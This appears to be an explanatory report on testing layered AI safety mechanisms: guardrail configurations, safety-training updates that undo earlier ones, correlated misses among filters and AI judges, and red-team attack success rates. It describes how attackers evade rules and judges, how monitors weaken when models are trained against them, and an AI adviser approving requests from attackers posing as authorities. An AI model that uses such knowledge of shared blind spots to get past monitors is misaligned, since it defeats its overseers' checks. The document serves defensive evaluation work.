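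Lee and colleagues give two reasons such a pattern would be plausible. The guardrails mostly check structured output, such as formal requests for an action, and Claude Haiku may have put more of its harmful responses into ordinary prose. The adviser's behavior also depended on the model behind it. The Claude version approved many requests from attackers posing as people in authority, while the GPT version rejected such requests, so the label "adviser present" covered two rather different safety mechanisms.

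In a second experiment, Lee and colleagues replayed 149 fixed sequences of attack messages against these two models and two others. Fifty sequences succeeded against at least one model, 37 of them against only one, and none against all four. Claude Haiku had the lowest attack success rate, at 8.7%, although it had done worse than GPT-5.4-mini against the newly generated attacks. A developer who tested only one model, or used only one set of attacks, could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about another model or set of attacks.

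The underlying model therefore has to be a factor in the test, and its values are the models the developer might use. If the office assistant could run on any of three models, the company could run the 13-test array on each, or 39 tests in total. This would cover every three-way combination of mechanisms with every model. Testing only the current model would take 13 tests, but the company would have to repeat them on any other model before switching to it.

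### Measuring interaction order in one system

None of these studies measures how many AI safety mechanisms must be set a particular way to cause a failure. Lee and colleagues switched their ten guardrails on and off only as a group, so their results do not show which guardrails interact, or how many. The limit of six factors found in software is a reasonable starting point for the code around a model, but the company has no comparable figure for its assistant as a whole.

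For a few important attacks, the company could measure the order of the failure, meaning the number of settings that must combine to cause it. Running one attack 59 times on each of the 1,024 configurations would take about 60,000 runs, which may be feasible if software stands in for the human reviewer. The company would then look for the smallest group of settings that always leads to failure. If the attack succeeds in all 256 configurations with the action judge on and human review off, and in no others, the order is two. If it succeeds only in the 64 configurations that share four particular settings, the order is four. Attacks that rarely succeed would need more runs.

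When the company can't feasibly test every configuration, it can check the assumption on a random sample. After fixing the problems found with the 13-test array, it could test 59 more configurations chosen at random. If none fails, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of all configurations would fail the same tests. If one fails and no group of up to three settings explains it, the company needs a stronger array.

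## Testing safety updates applied one after another

In the arrays in the last two sections, safety training is either on or off, like a filter. But a developer can remove a filter without changing the rest of the system, whereas each training step alters weights that earlier steps also altered. Suppose the company behind the office assistant trains its model to refuse harmful requests. A customer later asks the company to remove some personal data, so it trains the model again to forget that data. The second update may succeed but also weaken the refusals, and a test of the data removal alone would not detect this.

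### Measuring what the second update undoes

To find such damage, testers need three versions of the model: the original, the one after the first update, and the one after both. They run the tests for every risk on all three versions, including risks that neither update targets. *Defenses at Odds* summarises the damage with the Relative Regression Rate (RRR), the share of the first update's benefit that the second update takes away:

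RRR = (risk after both updates − risk after the first) / (original risk − risk after the first)

An RRR of 0 means the whole benefit remains, and an RRR of 1 means the risk is back at its original level. A negative value means the second update reduced the first risk further. If the first update achieved nothing, the rate is meaningless.

The testers then apply the same two updates in the reverse order, which produces two more versions. The table gives results for Llama-S, a model with about a billion parameters. DPO (direct preference optimisation) trains a model to prefer safe answers to unsafe ones. RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) disrupts the model's internal activity on content it should forget. Safety risk is the share of harmful prompts that get a harmful answer. Privacy risk is a score from 0 to 1 for how well the model can still complete memorised text.

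| Version of Llama-S | Safety risk | Privacy risk |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original | 65.4% | 0.704 |
| DPO only | 46.7% | 0.701 |
| RMU only | 63.9% | 0.072 |
| DPO, then RMU | 52.5% | 0.066 |
| RMU, then DPO | 55.5% | 0.036 |

DPO lowered the safety risk by 18.7 percentage points. RMU then lowered the privacy risk but raised the safety risk by 5.8 points, for an RRR of 0.310, so this order is a "defense conflict". In the reverse order, RMU lowered the privacy risk and DPO lowered it slightly more, for an RRR of −0.058, so there was no conflict.

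The two rates describe different risks, and the order with the conflict, DPO followed by RMU, ends with the lower safety risk, so the rates don't justify applying RMU first. DPO removed 18.7 points of safety risk from the original model but only 8.3 from the model that had already gone through RMU. The RRR cannot detect this interference because it measures only what happens to the first update's benefit. On the additive scale from the two-by-two experiment, the interaction for safety risk is +7.3 points for DPO followed by RMU and +10.3 for the reverse. A developer choosing an order should therefore compare the final levels of all the risks.

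The company may not be free to choose the order of the updates. If the customer's request arrives months after the safety training, reversing the order means returning to the original model and repeating both updates. Testing the reverse order would show whether this is worth the extra work. The company could also repeat the safety training after the data removal, but it would have to test this third update in the same way, since the added training might restore some of the removed data.

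The RRR can also be a poor guide to how much harm has returned. On the model Qwen-L, a fairness update applied after safety training raised the share of harmful answers from 0.6% to 28.7%, with an RRR of 0.417. On Gemma-S, an unlearning update raised the share from 40.5% to 51.9%, with an RRR of 0.697. Gemma-S had the higher RRR because safety training had achieved less on it, although its increase in harmful answers was less than half as large.

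Chance errors strongly affect the RRR because the risk after the first update appears in both the numerator and the denominator. If the true risk for Llama-S after DPO were 49.7% instead of 46.7%, the RRR would be 0.18 instead of 0.31. Testers should report the risk levels along with the RRR.

### Results for 144 ordered pairs

These figures come from ConflictEval, the evaluation in *Defenses at Odds*. It covers six defences, two for each of three risks.

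| Defence | Target | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Safety | Trains the model to prefer safe answers to unsafe ones |
| CAT | Safety | Trains the model to stay safe when small changes distort its internal representation of a prompt |
| NPO | Privacy | Makes the answers that the model should forget less likely |
| RMU | Privacy | Disrupts the model's internal activity on content it should forget |
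| Unbias | Fairness | Trains the model to unlearn stereotyped associations |
| TV | Fairness | Subtracts from the weights a change that had made a copy of the model more biased |

The researchers used a smaller (S) and a larger (L) model from each of the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with between 1 and 8 billion parameters. They first taught every model facts about fictitious authors for the privacy defences to remove. They measured safety on 404 harmful prompts, with three answers to each. They measured fairness by how far a model's choices between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences departed from an even split. Each defence can come before or after any of the four that target other risks, which gives 24 ordered pairs per model and 144 in total.

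Fifty-seven of the 144 pairs produced a conflict. Each type of defence came first in 48 pairs, and conflicts occurred in 30 of the pairs that began with a fairness defence, 18 that began with a safety defence, and 9 that began with a privacy defence. The highest RRR was 0.798, so no second update removed all of the first update's benefit.

The 57 conflicts include some very small changes, because any RRR above zero counts. When RMU followed DPO on Gemma-L, the number of harmful answers rose from 324 to 328 out of 1,212, which could easily be due to chance. Thirty-one of the conflicts have an RRR above 0.1. Scores on a broad test of knowledge usually stayed within a few points of the original model's, so most of the conflicts do not come from an update that damaged the model's general ability.

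The same pair of updates can have opposite effects on different models. Applying NPO after DPO removed 70% of the safety benefit on Gemma-S but further reduced the safety risk on Gemma-L. Other pairs behaved much more consistently, as these RRRs show.

| Order | Llama-S | Llama-L | Gemma-S | Gemma-L | Qwen-S | Qwen-L |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DPO, then NPO | 0.228 | −0.681 | 0.697 | −0.314 | −0.477 | −0.064 |
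| Unbias, then CAT | 0.600 | 0.724 | 0.637 | 0.301 | 0.659 | 0.526 |

The most important weakness of ConflictEval is that it trained each pair only once, so some of the changes could be due to chance variation between training runs. The 5.8-point increase on Llama-S would be convincing if repeated runs usually differed by one point, but not if they differed by five. ConflictEval does not report how much repeated runs differ, so its 57 conflicts don't show how often the same recipes would conflict if the training were repeated. A developer who finds a conflict like this should repeat the training before deciding how to respond.

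The results for CAT are stronger evidence, because it conflicted with the earlier fairness defence in all 12 cases (two fairness defences on six models), with RRRs from 0.188 to 0.724. This may be because CAT changes the model more than the other defences do. Its learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, was at least ten times that of any other defence. CAT also made the models forget much of the private text as a side effect. On Llama-S it lowered the privacy risk from 0.704 to 0.136, while DPO left it almost unchanged.

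This may also help explain why conflicts were rare when a privacy defence was applied first. A large later update tends to disturb what the model has already learned, which harms a carefully trained behaviour but can help the model forget.

The published scores for each pair of updates cover only the two risks that those updates targeted. So a safety update followed by a privacy update might have made a model less fair without being counted among the 57 conflicts. A developer following the full procedure would also measure the third risk.

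### How a later update may undo an earlier one

At each layer, a language model represents its input as a long list of numbers, called activations. *Defenses at Odds* proposes that the first update shifts the activations in a direction that lowers the risk, and that the second update sometimes shifts them back. The researchers examined this in 11 of the 144 cases:

1. They compared the original model's average activations on two contrasting sets of inputs, such as harmful and harmless requests. The difference between the averages gave them a "risk direction".
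2. They pushed the activations along this direction and kept it only if risky output became more likely.
3. They cancelled the first update's shift along the direction. If risky output became more likely again, the shift was part of how the update worked.
4. They measured whether the second update moved the activations further in the protective direction or back again.

The first risk rose in eight of the 11 cases, and in all eight the second update moved the activations back. In the other three, the second update moved them further in the protective direction. The results for DPO and RMU on Llama-S, applied in either order, also fit this pattern.

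The size of the backward shift poorly predicted the damage. On Gemma-S, NPO reversed about 5% of DPO's shift but removed 70% of DPO's benefit. On Qwen-L, CAT reversed more than all of NPO's shift but removed less than 5% of NPO's benefit. Other changes in the model must therefore matter too. The researchers also chose the 11 cases themselves, and in steps 2 and 3 they measured the probability of particular words instead of judging complete answers. The evidence supports a backward shift as one possible cause of conflicts, but not as the cause of all 57.

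If the explanation is right, preventing the backward shift should prevent some of the damage. The researchers tested this on six of the conflicts with a repair called Conflict-Triggered Directional Retention (CTDR). During the second round of training, CTDR penalizes the model whenever its activations move back along the first risk direction, but leaves it free to change in other ways.

| Model and order | RRR without repair | RRR with repair | Second update's benefit kept |
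|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-S: DPO, then RMU | 0.310 | −0.053 | 99.5% |
| Llama-S: DPO, then NPO | 0.228 | −0.434 | 97.8% |
| Gemma-S: DPO, then NPO | 0.697 | 0.000 | 96.9% |
| Gemma-L: CAT, then NPO | 0.222 | −0.439 | 100.0% |
| Qwen-L: NPO, then CAT | 0.045 | 0.000 | 100.5% |
| Qwen-L: Unbias, then CAT | 0.526 | −0.077 | 100.9% |

The repair removed all six conflicts and weakened the second update little or not at all. This is promising, but the researchers had already studied all six cases in detail. They compared CTDR only with the ordinary second update. A simpler penalty on any large change to the model might have worked as well, in which case the repair's success would be weak evidence about the risk direction. The published results also omit the third risk. CTDR requires activations from both the original model and the model after the first update, so a company that has deleted its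 old versions could not apply it.

### Effects on risks that an update does not target

A single update can also raise a risk that nobody has yet tried to reduce. Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *One Risk Down, Another Up*, compared 32 defended models with their undefended originals. They made 18 by applying six defences to three originals, and took the other 14 from public releases. Each defence targeted safety, fairness or privacy, and they measured its effect on the other two.

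After excluding cases where the risk was close to zero both before and after, Meng and colleagues had 166 comparisons. In 128 of them (77.1%), the untargeted risk changed by a statistically significant amount, with 83 increases and 45 decreases. Increases only slightly outnumbered decreases in the 18 models they made (42 to 37), but far outnumbered them in the 14 released models (41 to 8). Meng and colleagues conclude that most of the significant changes made a risk worse. This is true of the total, but most of the difference between increases and decreases comes from the released models, whose training they did not control.

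The direction of the effect also depended on the original model, as it did in ConflictEval. With NPO, a privacy defence, the share of harmful instructions that Llama-3.2-1B did not refuse rose from 37% to 50%. On the other two models, NPO lowered that share by 12% and 16% of its original value. The two studies share five authors and several defences, so their agreement is not fully independent evidence.

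Meng and colleagues ran each comparison five times without retraining the models, so only the random choice of words differed between runs. Their significance tests can therefore show that a particular defended model differs from its original, but not that applying the same defence in a new training run would have the same effect. A significant change may also be small, such as one increase of 2.3% over the original value.

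Meng and colleagues tested whether almost any further training would have changed these risks. They took four cases in which a risk had risen and gave the same original models a similar amount of training on school mathematics problems instead. In two cases the risk fell. In the other two it rose, but by less than under the defence (10.1% compared with 35.7%, and 19.9% compared with 56.3%). Further training in general may explain part of the increase in those two cases, but the defences seem to have had additional effects.

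Some tests can miss an increase in risk. A version of Mistral with a safety defence answered direct requests for private information as often as before, but attempts to extract real email addresses from its training data succeeded 60% more often than with the original model. With the same defence, Llama-3.2-1B refused more direct requests, but extraction succeeded 13% more often. A developer who uses only simple questions to retest the risks that a defence doesn't target could miss both increases, so each risk needs at least one more demanding test.

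Meng and colleagues also tried to reverse the increase in risk. They looked for neurons (individual units in the network) that lower one risk and raise another, and kept the weights attached to 52 to 165 of them fixed during the defence training. In five cases this reversed between 35% and 196% of the increase; a figure above 100% means the risk ended below its original level. As with CTDR, they had selected these cases for close study.

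A developer who measures so many risks with separate tools may get results that are hard to compare. Waheed and colleagues surveyed 11 software libraries and found none designed to measure how a defence affects risks it wasn't meant to address. Their library, AMULET, covers eight risks to security, privacy and fairness, and uses the same format for all attacks, defences and measurements. They extended it from images and tables to text by adding a language model with 3 billion parameters, and could reuse an existing privacy defence unchanged. AMULET measures the effect of one defence at a time. A developer with two updates could run its measurements after each one, but would still have to set up the comparison between the two orders of applying them.

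After each update, developers should also test the monitors around the model. Bengio and colleagues warned in 2025 that training a model against a monitor can make the monitor less informative. For the office assistant, the company would need to check that its activation probe still detects harmful requests after each update, even if the model's answers have improved.

### Predicting conflicts without training every pair

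Six updates have 30 ordered pairs. Testing them all takes 37 versions of the model, including the original and the six with a single update, and several times as many if the developer repeats the training. A method that predicted the conflicts could save much of this work. Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2025), in *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, propose one called Def\Con. It consists of four questions about an earlier and a later defence, of which any pair needs at most three:

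1. Do both act at the same stage, meaning before, during or after training? If so, go to question 2, and otherwise to question 3.
2. Does the later defence change the whole model or all of the training data? If so, predict a conflict, because it will probably overwrite the earlier one. If not, predict that they are compatible.
3. Does the earlier defence make use of a weakness in the model? If not, predict that they are compatible.
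4. Does the later defence remove that weakness? If so, predict a conflict, and otherwise predict that they are compatible.

Watermarks, which help a developer prove that a stolen model is theirs, illustrate the last two questions. The developer can train an image classifier to give a particular wrong answer whenever a picture contains a small white patch. This watermark is a backdoor, a hidden response to a trigger. Attackers use backdoors too, so the developer may later apply a defence that removes them, and that defence may also remove the watermark.

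Duddu and colleagues checked the predictions against eight pairs from earlier studies and 30 they tested themselves. For the new pairs, they trained small classifiers on pictures of clothing and faces, with five runs of each. They counted a pair as conflicting if, on either set of pictures, either defence did worse than it did alone. Because most pairs were compatible, they reported balanced accuracy, which is the average of the method's accuracy on compatible pairs and its accuracy on conflicting pairs.

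| Pairs | Compatible pairs identified | Conflicts identified | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Eight from earlier studies | 4 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 90% |
| Thirty new pairs | 22 of 22 | 5 of 8 | 81% |
| The same thirty after tuning | 23 of 23 | 5 of 7 | 86% |

The 90% is the least informative of the three figures because Duddu and colleagues had used the earlier studies to develop the method. The rise from 81% to 86% came from changing the defences' settings, not from better predictions. Def\Con had wrongly called one of the conflicting pairs compatible, and after trying 18 combinations of settings, the researchers found one in which the two defences no longer conflicted. Developers can sometimes fix a conflict this way, but a fair estimate for untuned pairs is 81%.

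They compared Def\Con with a simpler rule that calls two defences compatible only if they act at different stages. That rule scored 40% on the earlier pairs and 36% on the new ones. Calling every pair compatible would score 50%, so the rule was a weak baseline. Def\Con's errors on the new pairs were also of the more dangerous kind, because it called three of the eight conflicts compatible. In one of these conflicts, removing some of the model's weights to eliminate backdoors also destroyed much of its resistance to manipulated images, perhaps because the same weights served both purposes. None of the four questions covers this kind of conflict.

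Duddu and colleagues left out ten pairs in which both defences act during training, as happens when a company trains its model for safety and later trains it again. Def\Con's second question predicts a conflict for every such pair if the later update changes the whole model. All six defences in ConflictEval fit this description except TV, which edits the weights directly. Only 37 of the 96 ordered pairs formed by the other five conflicted. Def\Con would therefore have wrongly predicted a conflict for the other 59, although the two studies define a conflict slightly differently.

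Def\Con can also check three or more defences by comparing them in pairs. Duddu and colleagues tested a few combinations of three that Def\Con predicted would work, and reported that they did. They did not look for combinations of three that fail even though every pair is compatible, and a method that compares only pairs cannot predict such a failure. A developer could still use Def\Con to decide which pairs to test first, particularly when one defence relies on a weakness that another removes, but would also have to test the pairs it predicts are compatible.

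## Testing whether stacked checks miss the same cases

Training updates can interfere because they change the same weights. Two filters around a model can miss the same harmful requests even though neither filter changes the other. In the first example, filters A and B each missed 10 of 100 harmful requests, and 4 of those requests got past both. If their misses had been independent, we would expect only about 1 to get past both.

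### How overlap changes the joint miss rate

If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the miss rates of two checks on the same harmful inputs, the share of inputs that both miss is

joint miss rate = *p*₁*p*₂ + φ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The first term is the independence prediction, and the second corrects for overlap. Phi (φ) is the correlation between the two checks' misses, where each check scores 1 on an input it misses and 0 on any other. The square root is the product of the scores' standard deviations. Phi is zero if the misses are independent, positive if the checks tend to miss the same inputs, and negative if they tend to miss different ones. For filters A and B, the prediction is 0.01, the square root is 0.09 and the joint miss rate is 0.04, so φ is 0.33.

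A small φ matters more as the checks improve. If two filters each miss 1% of harmful requests and their misses are independent, 1 in 10,000 will get past both. If φ is 0.1, about 11 in 10,000 will.

Phi can reach 1 only if the two miss rates are equal, because otherwise the weaker check must miss some inputs that the stronger one catches. If *p*₁ is the smaller rate, the highest possible φ is √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₂) / (*p*₂(1 − *p*₁))). For checks that miss 5% and 20% of inputs, that maximum is 0.46. If their φ is 0.4, 4.5% of inputs get past both, so the weaker check stops only about a tenth of what the stronger one misses. For two checks that each miss 10%, the same φ means that 4.6% get past both, and each check stops more than half of what the other misses. Testers should therefore report φ together with the miss rates and the highest φ those rates allow.

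### Programs that failed together

Software engineers faced this question long before anyone stacked AI filters. In N-version programming, several teams each write a program to the same specification, and the system runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. The combined system should be very reliable if the versions fail independently.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They were told not to discuss the work with one another, and each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on the same million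 random inputs and compared the results with those of a program that had already gone through several million tests.

Six versions never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. If the versions failed independently, their separate failure rates would give about 126 inputs on which two or more failed. The actual number was 1,255, including two inputs on which eight versions failed. In one pair, the Irvine version failed on 936 inputs, including all 323 on which the Virginia version failed. Under independence, the expected number of shared failures for this pair is less than one. The pair's φ of 0.59 is the highest value that these failure rates allow, though it may look moderate.

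By Knight and Leveson's preliminary count, about half of the faults involved more than one version. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which can give the wrong answer after rounding. But this mistake caused more than one version to fail on the same input only eight times, so a shared defect does not always produce many shared failures.

The programs were short and most of the programmers had little professional experience, so the result may not hold for other software. Knight and Leveson concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than independence predicts, not that it is useless. Some advocates of the method criticised the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* argues that critics misdescribed it. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) reviewed the field in *Modelling software design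 diversity* and considered the independence assumption untenable. They accepted that several versions are usually more reliable than one, but found no agreement on how much more.

### Shared difficulty without a shared defect

Checks can miss the same inputs simply because some inputs are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software Subject to Coincident* *Errors*, imagine choosing programs at random from all those that programmers might write for a task. For each input *x*, let θ(*x*) be the share of those programs that fail on it. Two programs chosen independently both fail on *x* with probability θ(*x*)². Averaging over all inputs gives

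joint failure rate = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the probability that both programs fail if their failures are independent. The variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult, and otherwise it makes joint failures more likely. The formula gives an average over possible pairs of programs, so a particular pair may still fail together less often than independence would imply.

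Eckhardt and Lee's model describes program versions written by teams that were free to choose their own methods. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extends the model to teams that deliberately use different methods. Each method has its own pattern of difficult inputs, and the covariance between the two patterns replaces the variance in the earlier model. The covariance can be negative, so two sufficiently different programs could fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

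The table shows both models applied to a pair of filters. Half of the harmful requests use plain language and half use coded language. Each filter misses 10% overall, and the two filters' misses are independent within each kind of request.

| Pattern of difficulty | Filter A misses (plain, coded) | Filter B misses (plain, coded) | Joint miss rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Both kinds equally hard | 10%, 10% | 10%, 10% | 1.00% |
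| Coded requests harder for both | 2%, 18% | 2%, 18% | 1.64% |
| A different kind harder for each | 2%, 18% | 18%, 2% | 0.36% |

A tester who looked only at the total in the middle row might search the filters' code for a shared fault that isn't there. Comparing the filters separately on plain and coded requests would show the real reason. The bottom row shows why it can be better to add a filter with different weaknesses than one with a lower miss rate.

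Eckhardt and Lee also calculated how misleading the assumption of independence could be for a majority vote. In one invented population of programs, the average failure rate is 2 in 10,000, and almost 99% of inputs cause no failures at all. If the versions failed independently, five would bring the system's failure rate below one in a billion, but with shared difficulty it would take seventeen. If more than half of the possible programs fail on an input, adding voters makes a wrong majority on that input more likely. A panel of AI judges that decides by majority has the same weakness. In a stack where any check can block, adding a check doesn't make a miss more likely, although it may help very little.

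In a common-cause failure, one event disables several components at once. Engineers often describe this with a beta factor, the share of a component's failures whose cause also disables the others. If two classifiers are each unavailable 1% of the time and the beta factor is 10%, a common cause disables both 0.1% of the time, ten times the 0.01% expected if they failed independently. PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a guide to reliability software, explains that this model assumes the whole group fails whenever the common cause occurs. The assumption suits two classifiers that run on the same server, but not two that share only some of their misses.

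### Rules and AI judges on the same actions

In October 2026, Yang measured this overlap for checks on the actions of AI agents. The test set contained 1,119 actions, each labelled as one a system should block (560), allow (379) or warn about (180). Yang tested five checks: a set of 174 fixed rules and four language models acting as judges (GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5). Every check gave a verdict on every action, so Yang could count the actions that all the checks in any combination missed.

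The table gives the results for two pairs on the 560 actions that a system should block. "Send to review" counts as a catch. Phi is calculated from Yang's counts.

| | Haiku and Opus | Rules and Opus |
|---|---:|---:|
| Separate miss rates | 10.5% and 10.5% | 13.4% and 10.5% |
| Joint miss rate predicted by independence | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| Observed joint miss rate | 5.2% (29 actions) | 1.3% (7 actions) |
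| φ | 0.43 | −0.02 |
| Equivalent independent layers | 1.32 | 2.06 |

Haiku and Opus together let through almost five times as many harmful actions as they would if their errors were independent. The rules and Opus together let through close to the number expected under independence, even though the rules were less accurate than Haiku.

The last row of the table answers a practical question: how many independent checks would give the observed joint miss rate? Yang calculates it as

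*n* = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(*g*)

where *g* is the geometric mean of the separate miss rates (for two checks, the square root of their product). Haiku and Opus each missed 59 of the 560 actions, so *g* is 59/560, or 0.105. The joint miss rate is 29/560, or 0.052, and *n* is −2.96 / −2.25, or 1.32. In other words, the two judges together are worth about one and a third independent judges.

This count also has a minimum that depends on the miss rates. When two checks overlap completely, the count is 1 if they are equally accurate, but 1.3 if they miss 5% and 20% of cases, even though the weaker check adds nothing. Yang therefore reports the minimum next to each result.

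Pairs of judges were worth 1.21 to 1.57 layers, while the rules paired with one judge were worth 1.80 to 2.13. Using judges from different companies made little difference. Yang tested a DeepSeek judge on two of the three collections of actions, and its pairs with the other judges were worth 1.31 to 1.43 layers. A second judge from another supplier may therefore still miss many of the same cases as the first.

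Yang estimated how much of the judges' overlap came from difficult actions. For each pair of judges, Yang scored an action's difficulty by the share of other checks that missed it. Difficulty explained 31.8% to 61.8% of the extra joint misses, depending on which checks contributed to the score and how Yang counted reviews. The rest may come from difficulty that the score didn't measure, so it is not evidence of a shared defect. Yang also checked whether disguised commands were responsible for the overlap, but they fooled two judges together less often than other harmful actions did.

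### A better check that adds nothing

A check's standalone accuracy can be a poor guide to what it adds to a stack. Yang added a pack of rules for cloud systems to the original rules, which lowered their miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting reviews as misses. For each possible group of three judges, Yang then counted the harmful actions that got past all three but not the rules. The total over the four groups was 86 both with and without the pack.

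The pack's new catches added nothing to any group of three judges. Each of the four judges had already caught most of those actions, and every group of three had caught the few others. By comparison, adding the fourth judge produced 22 more catches across the same four groups. Even a crude list of 50 patterns that missed 85.7% of harmful actions added nine.

The same thing can happen with filters A and B. Suppose the developer improves A to catch five more harmful requests, all of which B already blocks. A's miss rate falls from 10% to 5%, which halves the number of joint misses predicted under independence. The actual number stays at 4, so φ rises from 0.33 to 0.54. To reduce the joint misses, the developer has to start from the 4 requests that got past both filters.

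A check can still be useful when another check catches the same cases. Yang's rule pack would help if the judges were unavailable, and a rule that needs little compute can block an action early, without a judge's review. A developer who wants the system to stay safe when one part fails might keep the pack even though it catches nothing extra while everything works.

### What counts as a catch

Whether "send to review" was scored as a catch or a miss mattered most for GPT-5.5, which sent 47 of the 560 harmful actions to review. The other judges each sent between 2 and 17.

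| Result | Review counts as a catch | Review counts as a miss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5's miss rate | 1.4%, much the best of the judges | 9.8%, similar to Haiku and Opus |
| GPT-5.5's φ with other judges | 0.15 to 0.25, the lowest | At least 0.33, similar to other pairs |
| Rules plus a judge significantly better than two judges (on one collection) | 6 of 12 comparisons | 12 of 12 comparisons |
| Harmful actions GPT-5.5 adds to the other three judges | 21 | 13 |
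| Layers for pairs with GPT-5.5 | 1.40 to 1.57 | 1.34 to 1.44 |

Yang counts these as five reversed conclusions, although some change in degree rather than direction. In each case, counting reviews as catches favoured the judge that most often avoided a decision. It also made that judge's misses look less correlated with the others'. Under that count, GPT-5.5 had only 8 misses, and Haiku shared 6 of them. The φ between their misses was 0.25, but the highest value their miss rates allowed was 0.35.

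Neither score is right for every system. A request for review doesn't permanently stop an action if nobody reviews it. If someone does, the result depends on the reviewer's decision, which Yang did not test. The company could send the office assistant's escalated actions to its actual reviewers and count a catch only when they reject a harmful one.

### An unrequested model in the data

Yang requested Claude Opus 5 for one of the judges and sent it the actions in 112 batches. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 50 of those batches. In 36 of those 50, the only sign of the substitution was the model name Yang had recorded with every call. Without that record, the results would have combined two judges under one name.

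The change also affected the collections unevenly. Opus 4.8 judged 79% of the harmful actions in one collection but only 32% in another, so a difference between the collections could have been a difference between the models. Yang had planned to analyse only the version that answered most batches, but that would have left only 279 of the 560 harmful actions. Yang instead kept all the batches and also reported the two versions separately. The rules correlated little with either version (φ = 0.05 for Opus 5 and −0.07 for Opus 4.8).

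In a further test, Yang specified the exact version of each Claude judge and confirmed it on every call. Individual miss rates changed a great deal. Sonnet 4.6, for example, missed 21 harmful actions, whereas Sonnet 5 had missed 95. But the misses of any two judges still overlapped strongly, and the rules' misses still overlapped little with any judge's. The overlap was therefore more stable than the miss rates, which a developer would have to measure again after changing versions.

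### How far the result extends

Yang's experiment did not include an attacker trying to get past the checks. An attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them, and the low correlation between the rules and the judges would then offer no protection. Yang compares the results with an earlier study by Alotaibi, Jabbar and colleagues, who used an adaptive adversary. They found a φ between 0.30 and 0.75 for all fifteen pairs of chatbot defences they could measure, but those defences all depended on the same model. Neither study shows how fixed rules and a separate judge would perform together under attack.

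The rules also had an advantage on most of the test set. They came from Yang's own AgentTrust project, which had tuned them on one of the three collections and used another to find gaps and patch them. Those two collections supplied 473 of the 560 harmful actions, and the rules missed about 6% of those 473. They missed 52.9% of the other 87, which came from an external collection. A check with that miss rate would let through about half of the harmful actions that another check misses, even if the two checks' misses were independent.

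Yang also ran the rules and the Claude judges on another team's collection of risky code, where every check missed most of the cases. For pairs that included rules, the misses were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence. These pairs still overlapped less than the pairs of judges, but a developer could not have predicted the size of the difference from the first test set.

Yang also did not establish that the rules and judges are independent. None of the four pairs passed the main equivalence test, and three had too little data to pass even if the estimate had shown exact independence. All four passed a looser test that required φ to be below 0.30, but Yang rejected that test because the pair of GPT-5.5 and Sonnet also passed it, even though Sonnet shared five of GPT-5.5's eight misses. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical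 Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail. A developer can avoid the assumption by measuring the joint miss rate directly, though estimating a low rate still takes many inputs.

### Recording every verdict

Many deployed systems stop running checks once one of them blocks an input, which saves time and money. If a test does the same, the tester can't see how the later checks would have handled the blocked inputs. The table shows what a tester would record for filters A and B, with A running first.

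| | B reads every harmful request | B reads only what A lets through |
|---|---:|---:|
| Requests B reads | 100 | 10 |
| Requests B misses | 10 | 4 |
| B's apparent miss rate | 10% | 40% |
| Joint misses | 4 | 4 |

Both records give the right number of joint misses, but the shorter one makes B's miss rate look four times as high as it is. If A failed, a tester using that record would expect 40 harmful requests to get through instead of 10. The tester also could not calculate φ, because the record doesn't show which of the 90 requests blocked by A would have got past B.

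During tests, every check should therefore record a verdict on every input, even one that another check has already blocked. Recording a classifier's score is better than recording only its verdict, because the tester can then work out the joint misses at other thresholds without rerunning the test. Each entry also needs the name of the model that actually answered.

Some checks have nothing to examine after an earlier check blocks a request. If the office assistant's input classifier stops a request, the output classifier has no answer to read. To get verdicts from both, the company could run the test in an isolated environment where the classifiers record their verdicts but don't enforce them. An agent that never receives a refusal may behave differently from one that does, so these runs measure how much the checks' misses overlap, not the attack success rate of the deployed system. Having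 human reviewers examine every input would be too expensive, but the company could add a random sample of already blocked actions to their queue without telling them which actions were blocked.

The same records show how much the checks overlap in their false refusals. This overlap is helpful because it reduces the total number of harmless actions stopped. Of 246 harmless actions, Yang's rules and the DeepSeek judge each flagged 17, including 6 that both flagged. Together they would have stopped 28, rather than 34 with no overlap.

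With three or more checks, a complete record is even more useful, because the overlap between pairs doesn't determine how many cases get past all of them. If three filters each miss 10 of 100 harmful requests and every pair shares 4 misses, anywhere from 0 to 4 requests could get past all three. Yang therefore recommends choosing checks that work in different ways and then measuring the assembled stack.

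## Testing the assembled system

An assembled test runs the complete system, with its mechanisms interacting as they would in deployment. In Yang's experiment, every check read the same fixed actions. In many products, though, some mechanisms also change the request or how the model answers it, and an attacker can keep trying until an attack succeeds. Adding up recorded verdicts is therefore not enough. *RADE* (2026), a proposal for evaluating deployed language models, points out that a check can score well overall and still miss the few errors that lead to irreversible actions.

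Alotaibi and Ahmed made the most detailed comparison of individual safeguards with the assembled system. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an older open model that has about 7 billion parameters and refuses relatively little. They then used an automated search to try to obtain harmful answers to 100 requests. They ran a new search for each request and safeguard, and ran the whole test three times, so each attack success rate below covers 300 searches. They measured false refusals on 100 harmless prompts written as counterparts to the harmful ones.

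| Safeguards in place | Attack success | False refusals |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 74% | 8% |
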